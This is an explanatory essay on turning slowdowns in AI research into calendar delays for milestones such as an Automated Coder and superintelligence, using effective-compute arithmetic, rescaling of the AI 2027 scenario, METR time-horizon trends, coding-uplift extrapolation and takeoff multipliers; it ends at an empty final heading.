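# Converting a slowdown in AI research into calendar dates for transformative AI milestones

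## Background on milestones, research speed and the measurement of delay

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often give a date for a milestone, such as the year in which AI systems can do all the programming at a leading AI company. Each date depends on an assumption about how fast AI research will go. If research goes more slowly than assumed, whether because computing power runs short, because a government intervenes, or for reasons nobody can identify, the milestone will come later. Converting the slowdown into a delay means working out how much later.

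Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster expects a milestone at the start of 2031, and then learns that research will run at half speed from the start of 2028. Research still runs at full speed during 2027, so three years' worth of progress remains when the slowdown begins. That progress will take six years at half speed, so the milestone arrives at the start of 2034. Doubling the entire four-year wait would give 2035, which is too late because it applies the slowdown to 2027 as well. If the slowdown began at the start of 2030 instead, one year's worth of progress would remain, and the milestone would arrive at the start of 2032, a year later than first expected.

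The *delay* is the milestone's date with the slowdown minus its date without it. If research runs at half speed from 2028, a milestone expected in 2031 arrives in 2034, a delay of three years. A harder milestone expected in 2032 is delayed by four years, to 2036, because more of the work towards it takes place during the slowdown. The gap between the two milestones therefore grows from one year to two. The *slowdown factor* N is the time between two milestones with a slowdown divided by the time between them in a stated comparison case, so N is 2 in this example. Converting N into a date also requires knowing when the slowdown starts and how much work remains at that point.

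"Half speed" is still vague. It could mean half the research work, half the growth in computing power, or half the resulting improvement in what AI systems can do, and these lead to different dates.

### The milestones

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an **Automated Coder** will arrive. This is an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. An earlier forecast from the same group, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), expresses that preference as a thought experiment in which the system replaces every human coder at a present-day AI company and can use 5% of the company's compute (its supply of computing power). The system qualifies if the work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

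AI research also requires skills other than coding, above all research taste, the ability to judge which experiments to run. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must qualify as an Automated Coder and also match a company whose researchers all had the research taste of its best researcher.

**Top-Expert-Dominating AI** (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. In the AI Futures Project's working definition, such a system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. **Artificial superintelligence** (ASI) must outperform the best human at the same jobs by twice as much as the best human outperforms the median professional.

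All these definitions refer to a system placed in the present day, which keeps the threshold fixed. Otherwise the threshold would rise each year as AI help made the human engineers used for comparison faster.

In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance that an Automated Coder arrives by January 2030, and an 80% chance by January 2035. Others expect more advanced milestones sooner. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Halstead's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo has since said he expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, meaning a phase in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

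### Distance divided by rate

To say how much a slowdown stretches, one needs a measure of the distance left. Most of the models use *effective compute*, E. A developer can get a more capable system by spending more compute on training or by finding methods that get more out of each unit, and effective compute combines the two:

E = S × C

C is the total compute used for training so far, and T is the amount used per year. S is *software efficiency*, the capability that a unit of training compute yields, relative to a base year. If this year's methods need a tenth of the compute that 2020 methods needed to reach the same capability, S is 10 relative to 2020.

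Saying that two training runs reached "a given capability" requires choosing a test of capability, and a different test may give a different S. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and adds that it looks increasingly doubtful that a single number for training compute can summarize what determines capability. Effective compute is therefore a convenient simplification, but most of the published conversions rely on it.

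Forecasters state distances in E on a logarithmic scale, usually in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. The *rate of progress*, r, is the relative growth rate of effective compute per calendar year. On the same scale, r = 1 means that E grows tenfold in a year. The time to a milestone then follows from adding up small steps:

time to milestone = sum over the remaining distance of (step in log E) ÷ (r at that point)

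If progress is constant, the time to reach a milestone is the remaining distance divided by the yearly rate. In a report on AI takeoff speeds from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the author guesses that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs about 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of them. At an average of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, crossing that gap takes 8 years.

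If the rate halves midway through a distance of 4 OOMs, with r = 1 for the first 2 and r = 0.5 for the rest, the first half takes two years and the second takes four, for a total of six. Dividing the distance by the average of the two rates, 0.75, gives 5.3 years, which is too short because the developer spends twice as long at the slower rate. When a slowdown starts on a known date, it is often easier to add up each year's progress until the total equals the distance.

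Both the gap and the rate it is divided by are uncertain. The same author thinks any gap from about 1 to 8 OOMs is plausible, which would take from 2 to 16 years to close at 0.5 OOMs a year. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a post that revises the Open Philanthropy model, puts growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original. With nothing else changed, a gap of 4 OOMs would take under four years to close at the revised rate and ten at the original one.

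The rate r also changes over time. When the Open Philanthropy report models human investment more carefully and includes additional bottlenecks, the 8 years become about 12. When it then lets partly capable AI systems speed up research and investment, the figure falls to about 5. So r depends on how far E has already risen, and a slowdown that holds E back also delays the help that better AI would have given.

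The same division works on other scales. The AI Futures Project also tracks the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and treats it as a linear function of log E. In August 2026 the group put the frontier at 161 points and its growth at 15 points a year. At that rate, a milestone 30 points higher would be two years away.

Because E is the product of S and C, its growth rate r is the sum of their growth rates. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that algorithms improve by about 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 OOMs. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, better software therefore supplies roughly half of the progress and more training compute the other half. If the slowdown in the opening case halves only the growth of software, r falls from 1 to 0.75, and the 3 OOMs left at the start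 of 2028 take four years. The milestone then comes in 2032, a delay of one year instead of three.

### What research effort buys

Software efficiency grows because people, AI systems and experiments work on it. *Research effort*, R, is the combined input of all three. The usual link between R and S comes from the economics of innovation, in a form that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 and that Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to AI. In the notation used from here on, the research law is:

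growth of S = R ÷ S^φ

"Growth" is the relative growth rate per year, and the units of R absorb any constant. The *difficulty exponent* φ (phi) measures how quickly further improvements get harder as software gets better. If φ were 0, a given effort would produce the same percentage improvement every year. If φ is 0.5, the same effort produces only a tenth as much growth once S has risen a hundredfold. Epoch AI writes this exponent as β in its software model and gives research effort a separate exponent, λ, which is part of R here.

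Under this law, if R halves and stays on its new, lower path, software growth halves at once but then partly recovers relative to the path without the slowdown. It recovers because S rises more slowly and so stays longer in the region where improvements are easier to find. A forecaster who leaves out φ treats the full drop in growth as permanent and overstates the delay. The AI Futures Project found the same error, applied to speedups, in the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress. The model implicitly set φ to zero, so a lasting doubling of research speed through AI help doubled software growth permanently. Correcting this, along with lowering the estimates of how much early AI systems help, moved the model's date for a coding milestone about two years later.

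Slowdowns often hit one ingredient of R and leave the others alone, most often *experiment compute*, X, the compute that goes into testing research ideas as distinct from final training runs and from serving users. *Elasticity*, a, expresses how strongly effort responds:

R grows as X^a

If ten times the experiment compute gives 2.5 times the research effort, then the exponent a is about 0.4, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5. The same exponent also applies to cuts, so halving experiment compute leaves 76% of the effort, and a tenfold cut leaves 40%.

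Much of the disagreement over compute slowdowns is about the value of a. The older *AI 2027* timelines model treated labour as the only input to software progress, which amounts to setting a to zero. Whitfill and colleagues assume the opposite in their main model, where experiment compute is the only input that matters. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a software-only singularity, meaning runaway progress from AI research labour without more compute. Estimates of a and φ vary widely, and round values should not be mistaken for measurements.

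### Four things a slowdown can mean

A statement that AI research "will slow down" may mean that an input grows more slowly, that an input is lower, that research stops completely for a time, or that progress slows for an unknown reason. The table applies each meaning to the opening case, in which 3 OOMs remain at the start of 2028 and r would otherwise be 1.

| What happens from the start of 2028 | Effect on the rate of progress | Delay |
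|---|---|---|
| Training compute and research effort both grow half as fast as before | r falls to about 0.5 and stays there | about 3 years |
| All compute drops by half once, then triples every year as it did before | r dips, then recovers | at most about 8 months |
| All progress stops for one year | r is 0 for a year, then returns to 1 | 1 year, or less with an overhang |
| Measured progress runs at 75% of the expected pace, nobody knows why | r is 0.75 for as long as the cause lasts | 1 year if it lasts throughout |

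The top two rows differ because halving compute once causes a fixed delay, while slowing its growth causes a delay that gets longer every year. Compute that triples every year recovers from a one-time halving in less than eight months, then stays that far behind its old schedule. Under the research law, when R grows steadily, the growth rate of S settles at the growth rate of R divided by φ, so halving the growth rate of R eventually halves software growth too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the half-life of this adjustment is a matter of months while compute grows as fast as it does now.

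A full stop in research is the simplest slowdown to convert into calendar time, except that some work may continue unobserved. Chips that arrive during a pause, or methods that researchers develop but do not apply, form an *overhang*, which developers can use all at once when the pause ends.

When the cause of a slowdown is unknown, forecasters have only the observed pace to work from. The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that reality was moving 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027*. Forecasters cannot tell from that figure alone whether the shortfall will persist, grow or close. The figure also depends on how progress is measured. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real research tasks AI can handle grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or benchmark trends implied. If he is right, a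 forecaster who tracks benchmark scores would see a much smaller slowdown than one who tracks work inside companies.

A published date may already include some of these delays, so it is worth checking before adding them. The August forecasts from the AI Futures Project assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't include any delay from a pause or regulation. But the group's model does include a projection of the leading company's compute. The group had lowered its projections of compute and staff in December 2025, which moved its forecasts about one year later. Adding another year for a compute slowdown may therefore count the same delay twice.

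### Calendar time and model time

*Calendar time* is time in the world, and every final date and delay should be expressed in it. Many forecasts instead use *model time*, which is time as measured within the forecast, for instance in months of a scenario or in years of progress at a fixed reference rate.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* follows the second usage. It estimates that software could improve by a further 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI has taken over AI research. It calls this 6 to 16 years' worth of progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. It expects the progress to come faster than that, with about a 60% chance that at least three years' worth happens within one calendar year.

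METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, concluded in November 2026 that development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judged by scores on well-specified tests. At that rate, a year of progress at the old pace would take about six calendar months. Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones reports.

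Mixing up the clocks can make an otherwise careful estimate wrong. Suppose a new rule sets developers back by 1 OOM of progress, and an analyst reports a delay of one year. That is correct if research advances at 1 OOM a year. But if the loss falls in a period when AI-driven research covers 10 OOMs a year, developers make it up in about five weeks, so the estimate is too long. Treating a scenario's timeline as calendar time gives an estimate that is too short when events run behind the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, six months in the scenario take eight calendar months.

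## Rescaling a scenario or a trend line by its observed pace

The simplest conversion needs no model of how research works. A forecaster takes a path with dates on it, measures how far along it the world has come, and assumes that the rest will go at the same speed:

pace = model time covered ÷ calendar time elapsed

calendar time still to go = model time still to go ÷ pace

Suppose a scenario places an event 24 months after its start, but after 12 calendar months the world matches month 9 of the scenario. The pace is 75%, and at that pace the remaining 15 scenario months will take 20 calendar months. The event arrives 32 months after the start, a delay of eight months.

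Any error in the measured pace goes straight into the date.

### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains many dated, checkable numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates a pace for each of 15 quantitative predictions for 2025, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted.

OpenAI's valuation is an example of how to calculate a pace from dates. The company was valued at $300 billion when the scenario appeared. The scenario has valuations reaching $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI's reached that level in October. Comparing only the dates, growth that took about two months in the scenario took six in reality, a pace of roughly a third. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing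 real software bugs, the scenario has scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run.

The group sorted the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the type of average. It summarized this as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, because seven of them concern compute. The group preferred categories because it was more uncertain about what a given amount of compute will make possible than about how much compute there will be. That seems reasonable, but the choice moves the date of a milestone by months.

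In August 2026 the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and arrived at the 70% to 90% mentioned earlier. Kokotajlo used 75%, which he converted into an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and added that 60% would mean early 2028. A start in April 2025 and about 1.7 years of scenario time reproduce both dates: 1.7 ÷ 0.75 is 2.3 years, which leads to mid-2027, and 1.7 ÷ 0.6 is 2.8 years, which leads to early 2028. The group's footnote confirms the reconstruction, with 1.75 years in place of 1.7:

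(2027 − 2025.25) × (1 ÷ 0.75) + 2025.25 = 2027.58

That is the beginning of August 2027. The same formula gives a date for any other pace:

| Pace since April 2025 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 |
| 70% | October 2027 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 60% | March 2028 |

An error in the observed pace shifts the projected date more when the pace is slower. A drop from 90% to 80% delays the milestone by three months, while a drop from 70% to 60% delays it by five.

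The footnote places the Automated Coder at the very start of 2027. In one trajectory from the timelines model behind the scenario, a similar but somewhat stronger milestone, the "superhuman coder", arrives in March 2027. Using March instead adds two months of scenario time, which become nearly three calendar months after rescaling.

The result also depends on the date from which the rescaling starts. Dividing the four and a half months between mid-August 2026 and the start of 2027 by 0.75 gives six months, or mid-February 2027. This is almost half a year too early, because it assumes the world was on schedule in August 2026 and slow only from then on. At a pace of 75%, the 16.5 calendar months since April 2025 had covered only 12.4 months of the scenario, so the world had reached about mid-April 2026 in scenario time. The remaining 8.6 scenario months take 11.5 calendar months, which again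 gives August 2027.

Splitting the calculation at today's date also lets a forecaster assume a different pace from now on. If the remaining 8.6 months of the scenario went at full scenario speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in early May 2027. At half speed, it would arrive in late January 2028.

The February grading applied its 65% pace to more than one milestone. *AI 2027* depicts a takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, over the course of 2027. Rescaled, the takeoff lasts about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. This longer takeoff is harder to justify than the later starting date. People did nearly all the research in 2025, whereas the length of the takeoff depends on how fast AI systems improve AI once they do most of the research, so a slow 2025 is weak evidence about it. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who graded the scenario, didn't adopt the rescaled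 dates as their own forecasts. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, with a takeoff of about one year, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, with a takeoff of about two years.

### What goes into the average

A single pace hides large differences between metrics, and sometimes within one. In the February grading, METR's coding time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, moved at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the scenario's pace, depending on which predicted trajectory it was compared with. The higher figure uses a central trajectory from the model itself. The lower one uses the trajectory in the group's originally published graph, which contained an error. Under the footnote's formula, an Automated Coder arrives in December 2026 at a pace of 1.04 and in November 2027 at 0.66, a difference of 11 months.

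Some metrics have little to do with the milestone. The August average included public salience, or how much the public cares about AI. The survey the group chose to measure it showed no movement, which was the group's largest error. Public attention has little direct bearing on when AI can write software unaided, though it may affect politics. Including it lowers the average pace and pushes the date back for no good reason. The group wondered whether it should have picked a better measure.

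Between February and August, the group also dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the very slow SWE-bench result, and its compute predictions for late 2025. It began to grade public and internal AI systems separately on how much they speed up research. The rise from 65% to between 70% and 90% is therefore partly due to a change in what the group averaged, and is not a measured acceleration.

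The measured pace can also mislead when forecasters revise their estimate of the starting point. The scenario included an estimate of how much AI help was speeding up software research in early 2025, made before METR published its randomized trial in which open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project later explained that this estimate was too high, and that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original one for early 2025. Comparing those two estimates shows almost no progress, but the group believes the speedup grew significantly over the year from a lower base.

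A made-up example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose that in a scenario AI makes researchers 20% faster at the start, and that gain doubles every six months. In reality the gain starts at 10% and doubles just as fast. After one year the real gain is 40%, which the scenario reaches after six months, so reality appears to be moving at 50% of the scenario's pace. After two years the same calculation gives 75%, even though reality has stayed six months behind the scenario throughout. An event four years into the scenario would therefore happen after four and a half years, but dividing by the pace from the first year would put it at eight.

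Grading the scenario at two different dates helps show whether its starting point was wrong or progress is slower than in the scenario. In the first case the lag stays the same in months, and in the second it grows in proportion to the time elapsed.

### Dating a milestone from METR's time horizons

A trend line can take the place of a scenario. METR gives AI systems tasks that skilled people have also done, and estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a system's success rate falls to 50%. This *time horizon* has grown roughly exponentially, so the wait for a longer one is:

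wait = doubling time × number of doublings still needed

The dates below assume, for illustration, a horizon of 16 hours at the start of April 2026. From there, a system needs about 3.4 more doublings to reach 167 hours, a month of work, and about 7 to reach 2,000 hours, a year of work. The doubling time depends on the period measured. In the January 2026 revision of its task suite, METR (2026) put it at 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Later estimates are mostly around four months.

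| Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| about 4 months | 8-fold | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 131 days | 7-fold | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | January 2028 | December 2029 |

The choice of doubling time moves the one-month milestone by a year and the one-year milestone by two years. Anyone who reports a delay because "the trend has slowed" should therefore name both doubling times and the periods they come from. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025 up to August, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer run. A forecaster who switched from the 2025 figure to the long-run one would report a slowdown without any new data.

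The estimated doubling time can change without any change in the AI systems. When METR revised its task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The revision lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

The trend could also slow partway. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months until April 2027 and every 196 days after that. Three of the seven doublings needed to reach one-year tasks are complete by then, and the other four take a little over two years. The milestone moves from July 2028 to May 2029, a delay of about ten months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives one reason to expect such a slowdown. It put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial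 and error on tasks with checkable answers) takes up a sizable part of compute spending and can't keep growing faster than the rest. Slower growth in total compute could also lengthen the doubling time.

The starting point is also uncertain. In May 2026, METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A system measured at 16 hours might actually manage 32, which would bring every date in the table forward by one doubling time, or three to six and a half months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives an update based on a changed set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people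 far longer than the original ones.

The trend's slope seems more reliable than its level for estimating dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in those task times as large as the typical difference between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a doubling time of four months. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

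#### Choosing the target

Even an accurate trend line gives a date only once an endpoint is chosen, and it isn't clear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to it. For the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years of human work to one, which alone brings the date forward by more than six months at four months per doubling. He and Lifland also shortened their median doubling times from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. These and other changes moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

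*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* dates a nearer milestone, one-month programming tasks, to the end of 2027 if the time horizon doubles every four months and to the end of 2029 if it doubles every seven. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds a few months on the faster trend and about a year on the slower one. The post advises against extending either line much past one month of work, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research, while limits on computing power might start to slow progress around 2030. These effects would shift the date in opposite directions, so the trend line can't be used to tell whether it will move earlier or later.

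The tasks may also be the wrong ones. Much of METR's evidence comes from work that a program can score automatically, where reinforcement learning helps most. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speedup on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, where the data were too sparse to rule one out. In METR's November tasks, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of them useful. Naam, whose data from inside OpenAI showed slower growth on real research tasks, argues that mechanical scoring favours well-defined problems over messy ones. His evidence covers only June to October, a short window for fitting a new doubling time, but it bears directly on milestones that require research judgement. Dates for those milestones based on the coding trend will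 probably be too early.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

Because of these problems with time horizons, Lifland and his colleagues now put more weight on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1, assuming that it doubles at regular intervals. The AI Futures Project calls this the best simple model for predicting the Automated Coder. Its three inputs are the present uplift, the doubling time of uplift minus 1, and the uplift at which a company would have an Automated Coder.

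Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. With a start in mid-August 2026, this puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

Suppose the doubling time lengthens to 10 months after the first year. During that first year, uplift minus 1 doubles 2.4 times, which brings the uplift to about 6.3. The remaining 1.85 doublings take 18.5 months, for a total of about 30 months. The Automated Coder arrives around the end of February 2029, a delay of nine months. If the doubling time had been 10 months from the start, the wait would have been 42 months.

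All three inputs are hard to measure. The next table changes one at a time and leaves the others at Kokotajlo's medians.

| Changed input | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 months |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 30 months |
| Threshold of 32 | 25 months |

These alternatives are plausible. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because developers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 averaged 4. The group's full model produces a threshold of 32 in its median case. Kokotajlo lowered it because AI systems can complete coding tasks even when they are less efficient than people.

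The doubling time rests mostly on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, that is a doubling every two months. The later survey asked about Mythos Preview, a system well above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The comparison is also less reliable because the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant exaggeration would have a limited effect on the doubling time, but a growing one would make progress look faster than it is.

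Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who both suspect a longer doubling time. Lifland saw the simple model's results before settling on his inputs, so his date is a less independent check than it seems. Brendan Halstead worries that the trend may not hold. AI systems might become technically skilled faster than they become careful and trustworthy, and insufficient care and trustworthiness could then limit uplift. This is one reason his 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 is lower than the full model's 70%. His concern has the same form as the 10-month case above, in which the doubling time lengthens partway.

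A reader of the August post raised a more basic objection. AI could make engineers 20 times faster while some small part of the work still needed a person, in which case no company would give up its engineers. The simple model can't account for this because it defines the threshold by speed alone. The full model includes the share of coding tasks that AI can do, which eventually reaches 100%, but that is an assumption of the model and doesn't follow from the uplift data.

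The group also bases forecasts on revenue. So far the leading company's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A forecaster guesses how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have and works out when the trend will reach it. If that figure is ten times today's revenue, the wait is a year at tenfold annual growth, or 14 to 17 months at the five- to sevenfold growth that the group uses as its median. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company devotes to customers, so its growth can slow down or speed up while the pace of research stays the same.

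Kokotajlo found that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for that date, since he chose the inputs without working out the dates they implied. But he chose all of the inputs himself, and the group concedes that its members may have been unconsciously biased towards what they already believed.

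### When the observed pace stops applying

Dividing by the past pace assumes that the inputs driving progress will keep growing as they did. The February grading corrected for this because the group expected training compute and staff to grow more slowly. The group first adjusted its full model, without this slowdown, to reproduce the rescaled takeoff of late 2027 to mid-2029. Adding the slowdown then moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, roughly half a year later at the start and a year later at the end. The 65% pace alone could not account for this extra delay, because it was measured over a year in which inputs were still growing quickly.

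Since then, progress has been faster than expected. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that development at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, based on the company's scores on a capability index. Those scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the speedup to AI.

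Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to this speedup puts the world five months *ahead* of *AI 2027*, less than three months after Kokotajlo used 75% of the scenario's pace. The two figures measure different things, since the August one averages many metrics and the November one covers only how much AI accelerates AI progress. Still, even the most aggressive of the group's August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. It had been rescaling the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone, towards the middle of that year.

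Simple trend lines give dates scattered around that forecast. Lifland and colleagues get July or September 2027 by extending recent progress in research taste, late 2027 from the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has taken over, and mid-2028 from employees' own reports of how much faster they work. None of these lines includes further speedup from automation. thezvi agrees with the direction of the update but thinks some forecasters are overreacting, and asks whether a forecast should be so sensitive to the exact points on one company's capability graph. The confidence interval partly supports his concern, because progress at 1.5 times the old rate would take nearly twice as long to reach a given milestone as progress at 2.8 times.

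## Converting years of human research into calendar time

For a period in which AI systems do most of the research, forecasters often replace the observed pace with two separate estimates. *Human-only time* is how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help. The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster progress runs with AI help than with human researchers alone. The multiplier rises as AI improves, so the conversion goes step by step:

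calendar time = sum over the gap of (human-only time in a step ÷ multiplier during that step)

Suppose human researchers would need four years to cross a gap, and AI makes progress 5 times faster during the first half of the work and 20 times faster during the second. The first two years of human work then take 0.4 calendar years and the last two take 0.1, so crossing the gap takes half a year. Dividing the four years by the average speedup of 12.5 gives 0.32 years, which is too short, as it is whenever the speedup changes during the work.

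How much a slowdown delays the milestone depends on what it slows and when:

| Change to the example | Calendar time | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | none |
| All research runs at half speed | 12 months | 6 months |
| Half speed during the first half of the work only | 10.8 months | 4.8 months |
| Half speed during the second half only | 7.2 months | 1.2 months |
| The multiplier never rises above 5 | 9.6 months | 3.6 months |
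| No AI help at all | 4 years | 3.5 years |

"Half speed" and "no AI help" could both describe slower research, but one delays the milestone seven times as long as the other.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, used this method for the part of *AI 2027* that follows the automation of coding. They started from a superhuman coder (SC), an AI that matches a company's best human coder but works 30 times faster, with 30 copies running for each of the company's researchers. They assumed that the SC arrives in March 2027. They also assumed that training compute does not grow after that, so their multiplier applies only to software progress.

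Their next milestone was the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), here with the same advantages in speed and numbers. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) then exceeds the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one. The last milestone was artificial superintelligence (ASI). Their median estimates were:

| Gap | Human-only time | Multiplier, start to end | Calendar time |
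|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The median dates were July 2027 for the SAR, November 2027 for the SIAR and April 2028 for superintelligence. More than a century of human research would thus fit into about a year. The 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

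The simulation raised the multiplier exponentially between milestones. If it rises by equal factors over equal amounts of human-only work, a gap of H human-only years with a multiplier going from m₁ to m₂ takes:

calendar time = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) ÷ ln(m₂/m₁)

This gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.16 years for the three gaps, close to the published medians. The published figure for the first gap is lower because it includes the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR.

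The forecasters estimated the human-only times mostly by judgement. For the first gap, they considered what the superhuman coder might lack. If it needed only new training environments of the usual cost, they guessed that people would take about two years to build them. If it needed much more expensive training or a scientific advance, they guessed about five years.

For the second gap, they assumed that each doubling of the total research done so far improves AI researchers by a fixed factor. They put the research needed for an AI as good as the company's median researcher at 10 years' worth, and the further research needed for a SAR at 5, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The step from a SAR to a SIAR is twice as large, so it multiplies the total by 1.5², from 15 to about 34 years, which leaves 19 years of work. If the SAR had needed 10 further years instead of 5, the step to a SIAR would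 have taken 60.

The multipliers are no more certain. A superhuman coder might make coding 100 times faster, but experiments would still take time to run, and people would still have to choose and interpret them. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the gain from each way of using abundant coding labour, such as running smaller experiments or catching bugs before they waste compute. Multiplying these gains gave 5.8, and they settled on 5. The same technique gave 417 for the SAR, which they thought too high, so they used 25, close to the results of two methods based on surveys of researchers. They acknowledged that if the technique's estimate is far too high for the SAR, it may also be too high for the superhuman coder.

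Professional forecasters at FutureSearch, whom they also consulted, thought humans alone would get from a SAR to a SIAR in 11.5 years, compared with 19 in the main forecast. But they expected the transition to take a year of calendar time, over three times as long as in the main forecast. They evidently expected much less help from AI, since 11.5 human-only years in one calendar year implies an average multiplier of about 12, compared with about 64 in the main forecast.

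In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with its AI Futures Model, which uses the term "AI software R&D uplift" for the multiplier. The new model lets compute grow, and it uses how fast past systems moved through the human range on other measures to calculate how quickly AI gains research taste. In the old forecast, each doubling of the multiplier took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if research taste were the only thing improving. The median takeoff is therefore slower, although with Lifland's inputs the model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median. The new model also makes very slow takeoffs less likely, because growing compute keeps progress going when software research stalls.

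### Delay and forgone progress

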